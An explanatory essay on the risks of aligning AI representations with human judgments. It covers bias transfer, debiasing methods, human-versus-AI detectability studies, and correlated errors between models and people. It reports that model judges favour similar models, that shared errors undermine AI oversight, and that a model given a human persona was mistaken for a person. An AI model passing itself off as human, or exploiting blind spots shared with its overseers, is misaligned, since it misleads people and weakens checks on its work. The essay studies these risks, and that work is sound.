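Suppose participants in an odd-one-out task see a man in a lab coat, a woman in a lab coat and a woman in a kitchen. Those who attend to occupation will pick the woman in the kitchen, and those who attend to gender will pick the man. If 60% pick the man, a method such as AligNet will train a model to give the two women a 0.6 probability of being the closest pair, so the model has to give more weight to gender than to occupation. The same objective teaches a model to group a lizard with other animals, and it has no term for whether a distinction is accurate,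 fair or useful.

The harm would come when the model generalises. In the earlier example of moral learning, a learner predicted a rating of 15 out of 100 for a new kind of theft because it was similar to two known ones. If people associate teenagers waiting outside shops with theft strongly enough to produce the same similarities, the learner would also predict 15 for a teenager who is waiting outside a shop and has done nothing wrong. Generalising along human similarities helps an aligned learner avoid unfamiliar crimes, but in this case it would also lead the learner to condemn an innocent person.

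Similarity judgments also contain cultural categories. Whether a grasshopper belongs with food or with pests depends on where the participants grew up.

How much human bias a model can learn depends on the items people judged. THINGS was built around kinds of object, so its participants' judgments probably reflect cultural habits more than stereotypes about social groups. But AligNet's student models are also trained to imitate SigLIP, and could pick up stereotypes from it even if the THINGS participants had none.

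### Word embeddings and implicit associations

The classic demonstration of human-like bias in a model's representations used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) compared such a model with results from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association.

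Caliskan and colleagues adapted this into the Word Embedding Association Test. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, it replaces response times with similarities between embeddings. The test needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word *w*, one computes

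$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

which is positive if the word is closer to the pleasant words. The association score is then

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all target words}}$$

Here is a small example with made-up numbers, using "health" and "love" as the pleasant words and "war" and "death" as the unpleasant ones.

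| Word | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| moth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| wasp | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.05, a gap of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.158, so the score is 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.9. With two sets of equal size, the highest possible score is 2.

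Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, the score would still be 1.9 if every value of *s* were a tenth as large. A high score therefore shows that the model separates the two groups consistently, but not that the association is strong enough to change a decision.

Caliskan and colleagues found a range of known human biases in GloVe, a word embedding trained on text from the web. Some were harmless, such as the preference for flowers over insects, and others concerned race and gender. A few matched real statistics, such as the share of women in different careers, so a bias is not necessarily an error. A model that associates nursing with women accurately reflects the current workforce, but a hospital that used it to rank applicants could treat men unfairly.

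The score combines comparisons much like similarity triplets, such as whether "wasp" is closer to "love" or to "war". A model that agreed with people on all such triplets would share most of the associations in their judgments.

It is less clear how much deliberate similarity judgments reflect stereotypes. GloVe learned its associations from ordinary text, not from such judgments. The Implicit Association Test measures split-second reactions, whereas someone asked outright whether a nurse is more like a woman or a man may notice the stereotype and avoid it. Training on similarity judgments could therefore transfer less bias than training on text.

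### Human-like errors in reasoning

People also make predictable mistakes in reasoning. In a *framing effect*, the wording of a choice changes the decision even though the facts stay the same. Patients may accept an operation when told that 90% of people survive it, but refuse the same operation when told that 10% die. If people judge the first description as close to "safe" and the second as close to "dangerous", a model that matches their judgments will represent the same fact in two ways. A model that reasoned better would treat the descriptions as nearly identical and would score lower on alignment.

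Centaur learned to predict participants' choices, including their mistakes. This is useful for simulating people, but an AI financial adviser trained the same way would learn to repeat common investment errors.

A model that predicts a human reasoning error may not make that error itself, just as a psychologist can predict a framing effect without falling for it. Models can also make mistakes because a prompt calls for them. In *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) describes an experiment in which language models passed as human partly because their instructions led them to make human-like mistakes. To link reasoning errors to alignment, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after retraining, on problems where the human answer and the correct answer differ.

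### Does retraining on human judgments increase social bias?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether retraining a model on human similarity judgments strengthens or weakens its social biases. The worry therefore rests on analogy with other kinds of training on human data.

The closest evidence comes from video generators. Developers often tune these with a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between images and scores the generator's output. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) traced social bias through this whole process. The study used 42 prompts about a person doing something, such as baking cookies, and 294 more that also named one of seven ethnic groups. Three vision-language models labelled the person's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video.

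In a study of video generators, both collections of human preferences were skewed by gender and strongly favoured images of White people. Reward models trained on these preferences exaggerated the skew, and tuning the generator with them passed it on. The videos shifted towards whichever gender the reward model favoured. Tuning also made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which made the videos look better but the stereotypes more persistent.

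Cai and colleagues compared a generator before and after tuning, so their result is good evidence that human preferences can cause bias. The result may not carry over to similarity judgments. Asking people which of two pictures is better invites them to favour one group, but asking which pictures are most alike does not. Tuning with a reward model also directly changes what a generator produces, while training on similarity judgments rearranges representations that later steps may not use. The study also relied on labels assigned by models that may themselves be biased, which weakens the evidence.

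AligNet would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could use photographs of people and workplaces to compute an association score for the original models, for AligNet, and for UnaligNet, the control trained without human similarity judgments. If both retrained versions were more biased than the originals, the likely cause would be the teacher model or the extra training, but if only AligNet were, the cause would be the human judgments.

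### Whose judgments a model copies

Most similarity datasets combine answers from many people, and the average answer may not match any one person's. Suppose half the participants pair a toy fire engine with a toy duck because both are toys, and the other half pair it with a real fire engine. A model trained on the combined answers will learn that the two pairings are equally likely, even though every participant was sure of their choice. Similarly, if only some participants hold a stereotype, the model will learn a weaker version and apply it to everyone.

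*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen et al., October 2026) measured how much is lost by averaging across people. It used data from eight people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs in an MRI scanner. Each person also had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 photographs inside a circle, placing similar ones closer together.

The researchers started from DreamSim, a model of average human similarity judgments that represents each photograph by 1,792 numbers. They made a personal version for each participant *k* by learning a weight for each number:

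$$S_k(i,j) = \cos(w_k \odot e_i,\; w_k \odot e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are DreamSim's representations of two photographs, $w_k$ is the list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Someone who pays close attention to colour would get larger weights on the entries that track colour. The researchers fitted the weights on 80 photographs and tested them on the other 20.

The average DreamSim correlated with individuals' judgments at only 0.245. The personal versions reached 0.314 and did better for all eight people. Part of this gain may come from adapting to the task, because DreamSim learned from the NIGHTS judgments, which compare variations of nearly the same scene. But adapting to the task alone would not explain why the personal versions also reproduced which participants judged alike. Across the 28 pairs of people, the similarity between two people's judgments correlated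 at 0.766 with the similarity between their models.

Chong and colleagues then used both kinds of DreamSim to retrain models that predict each person's brain activity. The table shows how well the similarities from these models matched each person's judgments, and how well they captured which people made similar judgments.

| Version of the brain model | Match with the person's judgments | Match with who judges alike |
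|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | −0.026 |
| Retrained on average judgments | 0.287 | −0.099 |
| Retrained on personal judgments | 0.377 | 0.508 |

Retraining the models on either average or personal judgments brought them closer to individuals, but only personal judgments captured how those individuals differ. Retraining on personal judgments made predictions of brain activity about 9% less accurate, compared with 7% for average judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight participants.

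Human biases can differ between cultures. A study in the survey by Sucholutsky and colleagues compared the rhythms that 15 Tsimané people, from the Bolivian Amazon, and 23 people in the United States tend to expect. Both groups favoured rhythms with simple ratios between the intervals, but they differed in how strongly they favoured each ratio. A music model aligned with one group would presumably fit the other less well. Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that choosing which people to match is a design decision, often an implicit one, and could cause bias in later uses. They do not test this with an experiment.

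A similar problem has already appeared in reward models for language. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that these models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a particular group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that collecting judgments from more groups would make a dataset more representative but not necessarily less prejudiced. A model that faithfully learned every group's typical view of gender roles would contain all of their prejudices, and someone would still have to decide which views to pass on.

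### Can developers avoid or remove the bias?

Models that have not been aligned with human judgments are biased too. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* notes that commercial vision systems have failed disproportionately often on women and on people with darker skin. Some models exaggerate the bias in their data, according to research cited in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018). The question is therefore whether alignment makes a model more biased than it would otherwise be.

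Alignment could also make a model less biased. For example, a model may have learned from web photographs to associate kitchens with women. If participants group pictures by activity, regardless of who is doing it, retraining the model on their judgments should weaken that association.

Developers can also try to remove a bias after training. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* describes early work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that embeddings completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker". Their algorithms aim to remove such relationships but keep harmless ones. The central step finds a direction *g* that separates words like "he" from words like "she", then subtracts it from words that should be neutral:

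$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

If "programmer" has a value of 0.3 along the gender direction, the subtraction sets it to 0, and the word becomes equally similar to "he" and "she".

This leaves the word's other coordinates unchanged. "Nurse" may still be close to "receptionist" and other jobs that texts associate with women, so a system that learns to reject one could end up rejecting them all. Developers also have to know which bias to look for, and tests for the same bias can give conflicting results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) analysed five reward models in depth and found that the model that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

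Developers could also align a model selectively, by leaving photographs of people out of the similarity judgments or by penalising changes to the similarities between such photographs, much as gLocal penalises changes to nearest neighbours. Either approach might preserve the benefits for recognising animals and objects, but leaving a model's existing similarities alone would also preserve its existing stereotypes. Cai and colleagues steered a video generator's bias by changing the mix of people in the preference data, which suggests that careful selection can work. Selection is harder when an association is both informative and unfair, like the one between nursing and women, and developers would then have to decide where the model may use it.

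### Telling AI from people

Human-like systems could also be harder to tell from people, which would help scammers and propagandists. Sucholutsky and colleagues list this among the possible risks of representational alignment, again without evidence.

The largest relevant study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided whether answers came from a person or a machine. The researchers summarised the results as *detectability*, the average of the rates at which judges correctly identified human answers and AI answers. Detectability is 0.5 if judges guess and 1 if they are always right.

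| Task | Human answers recognised | AI answers recognised | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Associating words | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Looking around an image | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

People were only slightly better than chance on every task. Simple classifiers usually did better, reaching about 0.78 for image descriptions and 0.81 for naming objects. The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from many labelled answers, while the human judges had no training. When Zhang and colleagues gave a classifier only as many examples as people saw in a training session, people did better than the classifier on image descriptions and colours but still did worse on word associations, objects and eye movements.

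The conversation result depends heavily on the format. In the main test, judges read a finished conversation on a set topic. When judges could put their own questions to a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, they identified the machine every time, sometimes because it refused a question and stated that it was an AI. Judges made some mistakes with a version of Llama 3 that had its safeguards disabled, but they improved as the conversations got longer.

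Many of the systems were old by 2026, so the averages may understate how well current ones imitate people. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a detectability between 0.44 and 0.56 across the six tasks. In the experiment Rao describes, judges talked to a person and a model and had to say which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a human persona, but only 36% of the time without one, so changing the prompt made the difference without any retraining.

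These studies measure behaviour, not representations, so they can't show whether aligning representations makes AI harder to detect. The word-association task suggests that the link may be weak. Word2Vec, a word embedding of the kind that reproduces human implicit associations, was the easiest system to detect on that task. Judges recognised its answers 58% of the time, compared with 41% for a version of GPT-3. A direct test would be to retrain a captioning model on human similarity judgments and check whether judges find its captions harder to tell from human ones than before.

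## Evidence on shared errors and loss of diversity

Models that learn to organise the world as people do will probably also organise it more like one another. This matters when a model or a person checks a model's work, because a second opinion helps little if both judges tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which researchers call *error correlation*.

### AligNet makes models more alike

The most direct evidence comes from AligNet, the method that retrains vision models on simulated human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on captions, category labels or images alone arranged the same pictures quite differently from one another before retraining, and much more similarly afterwards. They attribute the change to the hierarchy of human concepts. Pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together, and pictures from different broad categories, such as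 animals and plants, moved apart. But the retrained models had also copied the same teacher model, which would probably have made them more alike even if the teacher had not been fitted to human judgments.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a comparison that depends less on the common teacher. They measured how much nine AligNet models have in common with 162 ordinary vision models, using a "universality" score that they build like this:

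1. Each model forms representations of 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each kind of object. The researchers compute the similarity of every pair of photographs on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They break this table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more, and photographs with high values on the same dimensions count as similar. One dimension might have high values for food, another for round metal objects.
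3. For each pair of models, they match the dimensions one to one. The agreement *s* between two matched dimensions is the squared cosine between their lists of values.
4. They shuffle one model's photographs 1,000 times and find the agreement *a* that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The corrected agreement is (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or zero if that is negative.
5. A dimension's score is its average corrected agreement with all the other models, and a model's score is the average over its 50 dimensions.

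For example, if a food dimension agrees with its counterpart at 0.46 and the chance threshold is 0.10, the corrected agreement is 0.36/0.90 = 0.4.

The 162 reference models averaged 0.196, while random noise scored 0.030. AligNet training raised the score in eight of the nine models, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.011 to 0.100, so the true effect could be small or nearly twice the estimate. The reference models were not trained on AligNet's labels, so students copying one teacher can't fully explain the increase. But the teacher might have unusually typical representations. Scoring UnaligNet, the control trained without human judgments, would test this.

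The retrained models still differ a great deal. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the breakdown on the same model, the dimensions had a median agreement of 0.84, far above 0.258. Dimensions that few models share contribute about as much to a model's similarities as widely shared ones.

The diversity that models lose may not be very useful. People judged whether the photographs with the highest values on each dimension had anything in common. They saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones, which mostly reflected recognisable concepts. The shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better. However, Mahner and colleagues did not count the models' mistakes, and two models that share an "animal" dimension may both use it to get the right answer.

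### What correlated errors cost

Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of 1,000 cases. The first makes 200 mistakes. If the judges' errors are independent, the second is also wrong on 20% of those 200 cases and can catch the other 160 mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the second misses 60% and can catch only 80. In general, if both judges have an error rate *e* and their errors correlate at ρ, the share that the second one misses is

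$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = e + \rho\,(1-e)$$

which here is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

| Error correlation | First judge's mistakes that the second misses | Cases both get wrong, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 120 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 160 |
| 1 | 100% | 200 |

The second judge is equally accurate in every row, so testing each judge separately would not reveal the difference.

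### People and models as a check on each other

Researchers who compare people with image models often use *error consistency*. It compares how often two judges are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If they share 120 mistakes out of 1,000 cases, they are both right on 720 and so match on 84%. Their agreement beyond chance, κ, is then (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

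*LAION-C* (2025), which tests vision models on images unlike those they were trained on, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) found that errors were most similar overall between two models, less similar between two people, and least similar between a person and a model.

A person and an AI model should be able to catch many of each other's mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) studied this possibility with a mathematical model that combines human and AI confidence. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), the 2022 model gives conditions under which a human–AI team beats a team of several people or several AI models.

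More recent data confirm that combining human and AI judgments could improve accuracy, but also show that this is hard to do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right answer when the two differed would give 78.0% accuracy.

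The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Adding people to a model therefore offered more room for improvement than adding a second model. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes, so there would be less room for improvement on tasks that models nearly always get right.

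Nobody knows in advance whether to trust the human's answer or the AI's, and the automatic selection methods that Shi and colleagues tried worked poorly. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best selection rule for each combination, the team scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of its two members.

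People's right and wrong answers matched the AI's more closely when they could see its suggestions. With three candidate answers from Sonnet, people were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong in a separate test, compared with 36.7% without help. Their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher on questions that Sonnet had got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The study did not treat the comparison as a causal test, but accuracy on questions the model had got wrong fell similarly with a different kind of help from Gemini.

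Byun and Wilder explain why even a rational person may struggle to benefit from a model. If she knows exactly how the model's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them helps. Usually she doesn't. Let δ be the weakest link between the model's forecasts and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the strongest link between the model's errors and her own, both measured as covariances. She can be sure of benefiting only if

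$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of her errors}}{\text{variance of her forecasts}}$$

If δ is 0.5 and errors make up 60% of the variance of her forecasts, she can tolerate a γ of up to 0.3. If they make up 20%, the limit is 0.1. She can accept less error overlap when her own forecasts are better. Byun and Wilder found that human and language-model errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

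People can also mistake a model's agreement for independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds in a mathematical analysis that a weak AI can make someone who does this less accurate than they would be alone. As the person's and the AI's information overlaps more, the AI has to be more capable to help the person, but it also needs less capability to outperform the team by itself. This narrows the range of AI capability in which the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

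### Language models that fail together

Using several language models protects against errors less than the number of companies selling them might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% if guessing) and 42% of the time on the second (13% if guessing). Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

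Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, so they developed a measure that compares the probabilities two models give to each option. It also corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models.

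Goel and colleagues then found that language models judging other models' work gave higher marks to those that resembled them, even after a correction for the marked models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Kim and colleagues describe how this happens: a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two models were more different, as the theory of weak-to-strong generalisation predicts.

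More recent models can still share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it weighted weaker models equally, but those models would have outvoted the correct answer less often if their mistakes had been spread over different options.

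Figures like these depend heavily on the measure. Suppose our two judges are both wrong on 120 cases and give the same wrong answer on 72 of them. Kim and colleagues' measure would give 72/120, or 60%. The measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) would instead divide 72 by the 280 cases on which at least one judge is wrong, giving 26%.

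The correlation between models' errors can exaggerate how much they share misconceptions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. He concludes that they work like a single forecaster with some noise. But he defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two forecasters who answer almost 50% to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no misconception. The models probably do share biases, since all three overestimated how often events would happen, but the 0.77 correlation does not measure those biases alone.

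Shared errors can also affect the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with an expected 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of this gap is appropriate, because good recruiters should all reject an unqualified applicant. It is unfair to applicants whom every model underrates for the same mistaken reason, but the comparison with random rankings doesn't measure how many of them there are.

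### Do similar representations lead to shared mistakes?

None of the language-model studies above tested whether human-like representations cause shared errors. Models could also make the same errors because they were trained on the same web pages or because some questions are misleading.

Xu and colleagues tested models on altered photographs, difficult natural photographs and videos of people's activities. They compared the models' representations using CKA, which correlates tables of pairwise similarities, and compared mistakes using error consistency and a new measure called *misclassification agreement*. The new measure is how often two systems choose the same wrong category when both are wrong, corrected for chance. For example, two models agree if both call a bear a cat, but not if one calls it a cat and the other calls it a book.

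Within each dataset, models with more similar representations usually made more similar mistakes, and most of the correlations were strong. This supports the worry about loss of diversity, but this part of the study compared models only with each other, because the researchers had no human brain data for these images. The study is also correlational, so a shared architecture or shared training data could have made both the representations and the mistakes more similar.

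Retraining models to learn human categories could make their mistakes rarer but more alike. Suppose one model labels a photograph of a lizard as a leaf, and another labels it as a rock. After retraining, both might recognise an animal but call it a salamander. A person would also be less likely to notice this mistake, because a salamander is a plausible answer.

Whether greater accuracy makes up for this depends partly on how correlated the errors already were. If retraining raises two judges' accuracy from 80% to 90% and their error correlation to 0.5, they will both be wrong in 55 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent before, they were both wrong in only 40, so retraining makes them fail together more often even though each makes half as many mistakes. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3, they were both wrong in 88, so retraining reduces their shared mistakes. Existing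 models rarely make independent errors, so the second outcome is more likely when accuracy rises this much.

A smaller gain in accuracy may not offset a rise in the correlation between models' errors. If accuracy rises only from 80% to 82% while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, shared mistakes increase from 88 to 106 per 1,000 cases. AligNet's accuracy gains varied widely between models and tasks, so it could either reduce or increase shared mistakes. Mahner and colleagues found no relationship across existing models between universality and accuracy on ImageNet (a rank correlation of −0.04), so greater similarity does not guarantee higher accuracy.

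Researchers could use AligNet to test directly whether alignment makes models share more errors, by counting the images that pairs of models both misclassify before retraining, after retraining with AligNet, and after retraining with UnaligNet. Comparing these errors with people's mistakes on the same images would also show whether human-aligned models become less useful for catching people's mistakes.

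### Preference training and uniform thinking

Murthy and colleagues found in 2025 that preference training reduces the conceptual diversity of language models. This finding often comes up in this debate, but it concerns a different kind of training, which rewards a model for responses that people like rather than for matching their similarity judgments.

People vary, so a model that becomes less varied could also become less human-like. The finding is therefore a reason to worry about preference training, but it doesn't show that representational alignment has the same effect. Kim and colleagues cite related research in which a language model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, and the effect was stronger in models trained on human feedback.

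Zhivar Sourati and colleagues (not the Sourati who co-wrote the materials study) argue in a 2026 paper that wide use of the same language models makes people's thinking more uniform. The cause here is that many people consult the same few systems, so their thinking could also converge if they all took advice from one model with very unusual representations.

The evidence for such an influence is mixed. People in Shi and colleagues' study moved towards the model's answers when they saw its suggestions. Spiro looked for a similar effect in 179 public forecasts that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards what language models predicted, but movement towards the eventual outcome explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Its forecasters were also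 more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to defer to them.

### Can models be both human-like and diverse?

Some convergence is desirable, since two perfect models would give identical answers. Some apparent shared mistakes may also be correct answers. If a test's answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be counted as making the same error. This could partly explain why more accurate models seem to share more mistakes, but it is unlikely to explain most of the agreement among weaker models, which get many more questions wrong.

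Developers could also align different models with different people, as with the personalised versions of DreamSim. This would help most with mistakes that only some people make. Models aligned with ten different people might still all learn framing effects, because nearly everyone is susceptible to them.

A third option is to leave some models unaligned, or to train them to be right where people are wrong. The search for "alien" hypotheses in materials science applies a similar idea. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) studies the trade-off in decision-making. It uses "alignment" to mean agreement with people's decisions, not similarity between representations. In its model, people ignore the AI when they feel confident. When they are unsure, the chance that they follow its advice equals the share of cases where they were confident and it agreed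 with them, out of all the cases where they were confident. If the AI disagrees with them on 30% of the cases where they are confident, they follow its advice only 70% of the time when they are unsure.

Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training one model to agree more with people makes it worse at correcting them. They therefore use two models, one that agrees with people when they are likely to be confident and one that specialises in cases where people are unsure. In a simulation based on people's recorded accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. A drawback is that people trust the first model partly because it agrees with their confident mistakes, and they might trust the method less if they learned how it worked.

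An unaligned model can still share errors with others, as the language models show, and a model whose errors are independent can still be a poor checker. Suppose the first judge from the earlier example can choose between two partners. One is right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent of the judge's. The other is right 80% of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the judge's. Both would miss 40% of the judge's mistakes, but the less accurate partner would wrongly dispute 320 of the judge's 800 correct answers, compared with 120 for the more accurate one.
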